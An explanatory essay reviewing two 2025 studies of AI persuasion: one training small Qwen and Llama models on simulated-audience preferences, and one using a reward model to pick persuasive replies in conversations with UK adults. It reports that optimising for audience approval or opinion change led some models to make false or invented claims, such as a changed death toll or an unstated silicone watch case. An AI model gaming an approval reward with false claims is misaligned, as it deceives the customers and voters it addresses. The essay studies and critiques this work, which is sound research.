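A reward based on an audience's reaction can also favor false claims that the audience can't check. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained small Qwen and Llama models to sell products, campaign for election candidates and write social media posts about the news. For each task, the model wrote competing drafts, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write drafts like the winner. In the version shown in the table, training also taught the model to predict the audience's comments.

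Another model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Flagged texts before training | Flagged texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| News posts, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
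| News posts, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

These results are less dramatic than the paper's summary suggests. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but no one made any actual purchases. The 6.3% is how far the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%, and it comes from a different training method than the 14.0%. The rise in deception amounts to about three more flagged pitches out of 1,024. For elections, the summary combines one model's gain in votes with another model's rise in disinformation.

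The clearest increase was in Qwen's news posts, where the number flagged rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49, far more than chance could plausibly explain. In one post, the trained model changed a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. But Llama's news posts became more accurate, and each of the other changes in the table is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The audience's taste may not fully explain the Qwen result either. Choosing between two drafts can at most double the share of false posts, yet that share nearly tripled after training. Fine-tuning itself, or learning to predict the comments, may have contributed. Training another model on randomly chosen drafts would help separate these effects.

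The simulated audience saw only the competing texts, so it couldn't penalize invented details. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned the material. Real customers could return the case if it were made of something else.

The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. In the main experiments, each simulated person had a biography. When the researchers used demographic details such as age and income instead, training still raised win rates, and misleading sales claims and populist language still increased, but disinformation in the election texts didn't rise on average.

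El and Zou checked one of the simulated gains with real people, who read pairs of product descriptions and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% from simulated shoppers. Like the simulated shoppers, the participants didn't buy or use the products.

The researchers also report that false claims appeared even when they told the models to stay truthful. When they tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's service blocked the job, but they found no comparable restriction for the sales or social media tasks.

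The evidence from real people is better for political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Most talked with a model that tried to change their mind on a political issue, and reported their opinion before and after. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict changes of opinion. In later conversations, they used it to select the reply predicted to be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates at each turn.

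With open models, this selection shifted opinions by an extra 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made their claims 4.9 points more accurate but not clearly more persuasive.

More persuasive models tended to make more factual claims and get more of them wrong. For example, models told to argue with facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models just told to be persuasive. But under that instruction, only 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because when the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

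The reward model must have selected for something besides the number of claims, because it added only about 1.2 claims per conversation. Across the different instructions, each extra claim went with a shift in opinion of about 0.3 points, so the added claims would account for only about 0.35 points of the reward model's 2.3-point gain.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a system would make 22.1 factual claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average conversation in the experiments.

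The best explanation for the loss of accuracy is that the reward model scored changes of opinion, not accuracy. The researchers didn't test a reward that also penalized false claims. Since deliberate fabrication didn't make the model more persuasive, such a penalty might improve accuracy without making the model much less persuasive.
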